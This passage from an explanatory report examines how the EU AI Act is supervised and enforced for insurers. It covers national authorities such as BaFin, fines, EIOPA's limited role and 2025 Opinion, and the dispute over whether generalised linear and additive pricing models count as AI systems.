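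Germany chose the default and made its financial supervisor, BaFin, responsible. BaFin began overseeing AI systems in the financial sector as soon as the implementing law came into force on 29 July 2026, according to PwC's *KI-Systeme des Finanzsektors werden ab sofort überwacht* (2026). The law, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (the federal law gazette), gives BaFin this role even for banks that the European Central Bank supervises. When the law was still a draft, the law firm Heuking (2026) listed actuarial risk assessments among BaFin's tasks.

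The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, can be responsible for other AI systems in the same company. An insurer would answer to BaFin for its mortality score and probably to the Bundesnetzagentur for software that ranks job applicants. The cooperative banks' association BVR objected to this division in *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, its comments on the government's bill, and wanted BaFin to cover all of a bank's AI.

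Italy and Ireland also rely on their financial supervisors. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives the role to IVASS, the insurance supervisor, alongside the central bank and the securities regulator. Ireland's 2025 designations include its Central Bank, which supervises both insurers and banks. In September 2025, the French government proposed giving the role to the ACPR, which also supervises both. A life insurer in any of these countries would thus deal with an authority that already supervises it.

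The boundary may still cause disputes. Ireland asked for a definition of "financial institution" during the Omnibus negotiations, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of governments' comments. The adopted text does not include one.

The AI Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. Under the amended Article 75, national authorities still supervise systems that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their services. This exception applies only when a financial institution is the provider. If a company such as OpenAI built an underwriting tool on its own model and sold it to an insurer, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as provider, while the national supervisor would oversee the insurer as deployer.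 There is no equivalent exception for AI built into very large online platforms or search engines.

### Powers and fines

The authority can demand the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as its work requires. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have not settled the matter. The German insurers' association GDV noted that the authority can also order corrections or the recall of a system. After a recall, an insurer would have to switch to another pricing method, perhaps at short notice.

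EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal database entry, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching most duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving misleading information. The higher figure applies to large companies, so an insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for most breaches. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a small insurer with a turnover of €40 million could be fined at most €1.2 million. The AI Omnibus extended the lower limit to somewhat larger "small mid-caps".

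The higher ceiling covers providers' duties and deployers' duties under Article 26, but Article 99(4) does not list the rights assessment or the right to an explanation. Two of the duties that matter most to applicants therefore have weaker protection at EU level than the duty to keep logs. Member states must set penalties for any infringement, so the penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law. Where the AI Office is in charge, however, the 3% ceiling covers breaches of any applicable provision.

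### Can an insurance supervisor judge fundamental rights?

Insurance supervisors are well suited to this work because they employ people who understand actuarial models and already have access to insurers' records. A second authority would need years to build the same knowledge. The GDV welcomed BaFin's role because it builds on existing structures. Insurers must submit their rights assessments, so the supervisor can also compare how different companies treat the same risk.

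But a financial supervisor's first concern is whether an insurer can pay its claims, and this can conflict with fairness. For example, using postcodes in a mortality score improves its predictions, which makes the insurer financially safer, but postcodes also partly reveal ethnic origin, so using them may discriminate indirectly. Insurance supervisors have experience with consumer protection through the IDD, but they rarely decide discrimination cases, which are mainly for equality bodies and courts.

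Article 70 of the Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and staff, with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights. The duties were postponed partly because those authorities were not in place on time, which suggests that many states were not ready. "We do not check every single AI system in every financial company," BaFin representative Jens Obermöller said in *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor* (Fiedler, 2026). Selective checking is reasonable for an authority with thousands of companies to supervise, but since insurers assess their own systems before launch, some scores may never get an independent check.

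Equality bodies and data protection authorities can supply some of the missing expertise. The original Act let them request AI Act documentation directly from companies. Under the amended Article 77, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the insurer if necessary and hand it over without undue delay. They keep any powers they have under other laws to approach companies directly. The change spares insurers duplicate requests, but an equality body without such powers now depends on how quickly the financial supervisor responds. If the documents are not enough to establish discrimination, an equality body can ask the supervisor to organise a technical test of the system.

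Fiedler reported in *KI-Verordnung* (February 2026) that data protection authorities in Germany will continue their own checks alongside BaFin's. The Bundesrat's *Drucksache 375/26* (2026) provides for a committee of federal and state authorities on AI, but its stated purpose is to coordinate market surveillance authorities. The committee would not by itself settle a disagreement between BaFin and a data protection authority over the same mortality score. For example, BaFin might accept a health variable because it predicts deaths well, while the data protection authority finds that the insurer had no right to collect it.

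## What EIOPA can do, and the dispute over linear models

EIOPA can advise on how the AI Act applies to insurers, but it cannot enforce the Act. In 2026 it wrote twice to the EU institutions asking for an exception for generalised linear models (GLMs), the formulas insurers have used for decades. The legislators amended the Act that July, apparently without granting the request. The Commission could still give insurers most of what they want by stating in its guidelines that a GLM is not an AI system.

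### EIOPA's powers

EIOPA's founding law, Regulation (EU) No 1094/2010, gives it influence mainly over national supervisors. Under Article 16 it can issue non-binding guidelines, but each supervisor must declare within two months whether it will comply, and explain why if it won't. Under Article 29 it can also issue opinions to build a common supervisory culture, and supervisors do not have to respond to those. EIOPA also gives its views to the EU institutions as "an advisory body of the European Commission", according to its web page on its correspondence.

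EIOPA can bind an insurer directly only in exceptional cases, for example when a national supervisor breaches EU insurance law and then ignores a formal opinion from the Commission. This power covers the financial laws named in EIOPA's founding regulation and other laws that give EIOPA tasks. The AI Act is not one of these laws, so EIOPA could not use the power to stop a life insurer from relying on an unlawful mortality score.

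The AI Act gives EIOPA a very limited role. Under Article 65, the AI Board has one representative per member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the Commission's AI Office attends without a vote. Other EU bodies, including EIOPA, can attend only if the Board invites them to discuss something relevant to them. In 2022 EIOPA asked for the European Supervisory Authorities to take part in the Board so that they could connect the financial sector with other sectors that use AI. EIOPA is also not a permanent member of the Act's advisory forum. National authorities that check banks' AI must pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank, but the Act contains no similar requirement to report to EIOPA.

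EIOPA has more practical influence than this suggests, because the heads of the national insurance supervisors sit on its Board of Supervisors. In countries such as Germany and Italy, these supervisors also enforce the AI Act against insurers. If they agree on an approach at EIOPA, they can apply it at home, within the limits of the Act.

### The August 2025 Opinion

In 2022 EIOPA offered to write guidelines on AI, but it eventually chose a softer instrument and published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* on 6 August 2025. The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors and interprets existing law, chiefly Solvency II, the IDD and the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance (DORA). It covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor lists as high-risk. EIOPA left out high-risk systems to avoid overlapping rules, although insurance law applies to them too.

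An AI system that prices life insurance therefore has to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties, while one that prices motor insurance comes under the Opinion:

| Matter | Motor insurance pricing | Life insurance pricing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main rules | Insurance law, as EIOPA interprets it | Insurance law and the AI Act's high-risk duties |
| Bias in data | Reasonable efforts to remove it | Duty to look for it and correct it |
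| Effect on customers | Assessment scaled to the system's impact | Fundamental rights impact assessment, sent to the authority |
| Explanation | Expected if the customer asks | Legal right under Article 86, unless other EU law gives one |
| Public EU register | No | Yes |

Under EIOPA's first principle, proportionality, a car insurer would first estimate how much its pricing model could affect customers and the company's own finances, then choose safeguards to match. The criteria include the number of customers, the sensitivity of the data, the model's autonomy and whether the law makes the cover compulsory. Drivers in the EU must have liability insurance, so a motor pricing model needs a fuller assessment than a tool that sorts incoming mail.

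On fairness, EIOPA expects insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful proxies. A proxy is a permitted factor, such as location, that indirectly reveals a forbidden one, such as ethnicity. EIOPA borrows two examples from the Commission's guidance on sex discrimination. Motor insurers may charge more for a larger engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, presumably because engine size is itself related to accidents. They may not set prices by a driver's height or weight, which mostly reveals the driver's sex.

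Measuring fairness is harder. An annex to the Opinion lists metrics from EIOPA's 2021 expert group and warns that some conflict with actuarial fairness, under which people with the same risk pay the same price. One metric, demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups. If one group of drivers has more accidents than another, an insurer that offers the cheapest tariff to the same share of each group will charge some drivers in the safer group more than equally risky drivers in the other. EIOPA leaves the choice of metric to the insurer.

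The remaining principles are more familiar from ordinary model governance:

- **Data:** training and test data should be complete, accurate and appropriate, including data that the insurer buys.
- **Documentation:** records should let someone reproduce the model. For high-impact uses, the annex suggests keeping the training data and even the random seeds, the starting numbers for random steps in training.
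- **Explainability:** an insurer can use a readable model, or use a complex one only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. If it cannot fully explain a system and has no suitable alternative, it should add other safeguards.
- **Human oversight:** the board is responsible for the overall use of AI, and the actuarial function for controls in its own field.
- **Accuracy and security:** the insurer should watch for declining performance, protect the model against tampering and have a fall-back plan.

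If an insurer buys the model from a vendor, it remains responsible for it.

In its news release, EIOPA (2025) stressed that the Opinion sets no new requirements. Insurers doubted this during the consultation. Insurance Europe objected that an annex on records for "high-risk use cases" contradicted the exclusion of high-risk systems. The federation also feared that supervisors would treat EIOPA's expectations as binding, according to Actuarial Post's *Call for greater clarity on EIOPAs opinion on AI*. That worry is reasonable, since few insurers would openly ignore their supervisor's expectations. The final version is more cautious and describes records that insurers "could" keep for "higher risk uses". EIOPA plans to compare national supervisors' practices in this area in August 2027, two years after publication.

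The Actuarial Association of Europe, or AAE (2025), raised a different problem with the boundary in its response to the draft. It noted that AI in motor or home insurance might affect access to essential services, and that claims decisions there can have "life-altering financial consequences". Someone who cannot afford to insure a car, for example, may be unable to get to work. The AAE asked EIOPA whether such cases need stronger governance. The Opinion addresses this only through its general impact assessment.

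### How many insurers use AI

EIOPA also monitors the market. Its *Impact Assessment Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) cites its 2024 report on digitalisation, in which 50% of the responding non-life insurers and 24% of the responding life insurers already used AI. A further 30% of the non-life insurers and 39% of the life insurers expected to start within three years.

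A later survey of 347 insurers in 25 countries of the EU and the wider European Economic Area found that about 65% were already using generative AI, which produces content such as text or computer code. Hielkema gave the figures in a speech in Vienna, as reported in GRIP's *Modern supervision in insurance*. The percentage counts all insurers that use generative AI, however little they use it, so it does not measure how many use it to assess applicants. It also does not measure the use of GLMs, which are not generative AI.

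### GLMs, GAMs and boosted trees

A GLM used for insurance pricing starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a number for each factor. Suppose the base rate in a life insurer's model is a 0.2% chance of a claim within a year. The model doubles this for smokers and multiplies it by 2.5 for people in their fifties. A 55-year-old smoker has an estimated chance of 0.2% × 2 × 2.5 = 1%, or €1,000 of expected claims on €100,000 of cover. An actuary chooses the factors, and a computer finds the multipliers that best fit past claims. Anyone who reads the formula can see that smoking doubled this applicant's expected claims.

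The model is called linear because the effects add up once they are written as logarithms. The German Association of Actuaries, DAV (2026), published an example for the yearly number of motor claims, using invented data:

log(expected claims) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × annual mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

When the coefficients are converted back from logarithms, each extra year of age lowers expected claims by about 2.5%, and each step up in regional class raises them by about 20%. The formula applies the same 2.5% reduction at every age, so it predicts lower claims for an 85-year-old than for a 50-year-old, even though accident risk tends to rise again in old age.

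A generalised additive model (GAM) can fix this by replacing the constant effect of age with a curve, fitted to the data, that can fall through middle age and then rise. The model still adds the factors' effects together, so an actuary can plot each one on its own graph.

Boosted decision trees are much harder to read. The computer builds a small tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant smokes or is over 50. It then builds a second tree to correct the errors of the first, continues for perhaps hundreds of trees, and adds up their results. Smoking might raise the estimate by 60% for one applicant and triple it for another who also has high blood pressure, so no single number in the model gives the effect of smoking. Accounting for such combinations can make the estimates more accurate, because real risks combine, but the insurer needs extra tools to explain a price. An actuary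 can add combinations to a GLM by hand, but a GLM with hundreds of them is not easy to read either.

### The letters of April and July 2026

EIOPA's Board of Supervisors agreed on a letter about these models on 24 March 2026. Hielkema sent it to Parliament, the Council and the Commission on 13 April, while the AI Omnibus was under negotiation. It was published the next day as EIOPA's *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026). *EIOPA – proposte di modifica all'AI Act*, by the Italian lawyers Faccendini, Tenaglia, Simionato and colleagues (2026), reproduces the two amendments proposed in the letter.

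The first would have added to Article 96 a paragraph under which the three European Supervisory Authorities "may provide input" to guidance on applying the Act to banks, investment firms and insurers. The Commission would still have written the guidance.

The second would have added an exception to point 5(c) for AI systems "relying solely" on GLMs or GAMs "under human supervision". It listed linear and logistic regression as types of GLM. EIOPA argued that these models are transparent and widely used, and do not carry the risks that justify the high-risk rules. It said that treating them like newer, more complex methods would defeat the Omnibus's aim of simplification. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026) reported that the letter also said insurers have used GLMs since the 1980s and the models are not autonomous.

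The word "solely" would have caused arguments. Some insurers use boosted trees to find useful factors and then put those factors into a GLM. The GLM produces the final price, but the boosted trees influence it through the choice of factors. EIOPA's own Opinion suggests a similar approach for explainability. Some GAMs, such as Microsoft's Explainable Boosting Machine, also use boosted trees to fit their curves. "Human supervision" is also unclear, since it could mean anything from an underwriter who reviews each case to an actuary who approves the formula once a year.

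EIOPA made its request late, in a letter sent less than four weeks before Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the Omnibus on 7 May. Neither amendment appears to have been adopted. Parliament and the Council explained the governance changes in recitals about the AI Office, the scientific panel and national authorities, without mentioning a role for EIOPA. They signed the Omnibus on 8 July, and EIOPA asked for the exception again two days later.

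This time EIOPA wrote to the Commission alone, in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The Commission has two ways to help. It can remove systems from Annex III by delegated act, but only if they no longer pose significant risks and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. It can also use its guidelines to interpret the definition of an AI system, though they cannot add an exception to the law. The letter was on EIOPA's public list of correspondence in August, with no sign of a reply from the Commission.

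### Is a GLM an AI system?

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system offer insurers some support. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve or speed up established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasoned that, although such systems can infer, they do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of use can be a sign of this.

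In its press release supporting EIOPA's letter, the AAE (2026) interpreted the guidelines to mean that GLMs are outside the definition. The passage does not fully support this reading, because it is about making calculations faster or approximating them, while a mortality GLM predicts what will happen to a person. It also names linear and logistic regression, but not GLMs in general or GAMs. The DAV welcomed the passage but still saw a grey area, because the guidelines are not binding and leave room for case-by-case assessment.

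The DAV argued from the Act's wording that GLMs and GAMs lack three features of an AI system. In its view, they have no autonomy because experts specify the equation, they are not adaptive because they do not change themselves in use, and they do not infer in the Act's sense because they only apply a known formula.

The point about adaptiveness is weak, because the Act says an AI system "may" adapt, not that it must, and many neural networks also stay fixed between updates. The argument about inference has a problem too. Experts choose the variables in a generalised linear model (GLM), but the computer estimates their weights from past insurance claims, and recital 12 of the Act includes learning from data among the techniques that enable inference. A fixed neural network can also give the same output whenever it receives the same input. The clearest difference is that people can read a GLM,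 but the Act's definition of an AI system does not mention readability.

The DAV also compared its motor GLM with a neural network fitted to the same invented data. The GLM's estimates changed smoothly with the driver's age, while the network's rose and fell irregularly in places. The comparison illustrates the difference well, but it does not show how often insurers' real networks behave this way.

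If GLMs are not AI systems, none of the Act applies to them, including when banks use logistic regression to score borrowers. EIOPA's amendment would have helped only life and health insurers, and an express exception for them might have implied that banks' models were covered. The excepted life models would also have come under EIOPA's 2025 Opinion, which covers AI systems that are not high-risk. The Opinion would not apply to models that are not AI, but EIOPA noted in it that insurance law requires adequate governance of mathematical models anyway.

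### Should readable models be exempt?

Actuaries have a good argument that supervisors' limited staff could better spend their time on systems that are harder to understand than GLMs. The AAE pointed out that people must intervene to calibrate a GLM or change it materially, and that established methods exist for checking its results. The DAV added that insurers lose a reason to choose a readable model if it brings the same duties as an opaque one. For insurers, Insurance Europe's *Digital omnibus supporting innovation and consumer protection in the insurance sector* repeated the older argument that existing insurance law already addresses many of the risks, and also cited DORA.

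Some public authorities also support narrower rules. According to the DAV, the European Central Bank has made a similar argument for financial services, and Germany's BaFin wants a narrower definition of AI. Some of the supervisors who agreed on EIOPA's letter will have to enforce the Act against insurers. They know the models well, but narrower rules would also reduce their work.

A readable formula can still discriminate through its inputs. Suppose a life insurer's GLM multiplies the risk by 1.3 for people in a certain district. Anyone can see the 1.3, but the formula does not show that most residents belong to one ethnic minority, or whether the number reflects their mortality or a shortage of good data. To find out, the insurer has to test for bias and consider who could be harmed, as Articles 10 and 27 of the AI Act require.

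The Act also classifies high-risk systems by purpose. Legislators were worried that people would be excluded from life and health cover, and a refusal based on a GLM leaves an applicant uninsured just as one based on a neural network does. Exempting GLMs would also take away that applicant's right to an explanation under Article 86, which the consumer organisation BEUC wants to strengthen, even though the explanation would be easy to give for a GLM.

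Transparency is therefore a better argument for lighter duties than for a full exemption. It simplifies documentation and human oversight but does much less to replace bias testing or the rights assessment. Compliance should therefore already be cheaper for an insurer using a GLM than for a competitor using boosted trees, which partly answers the DAV's concern about incentives. The cost to insurers is also smaller than it first appears, because GLMs in service before 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly.

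The actuaries still want a full exemption. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarised the AAE's position on 14 July. The association wants the Commission to confirm that GLMs, GAMs, mortality tables and Cox models (which estimate how factors affect the time until an event such as death) are not AI systems. Mortality tables are the easiest to exclude because they are fixed. Hadjistyllis expects the Commission's final guidelines to decide whether GLMs are AI systems. Those guidelines will not be binding, so a refused applicant could still ask a court to rule differently.
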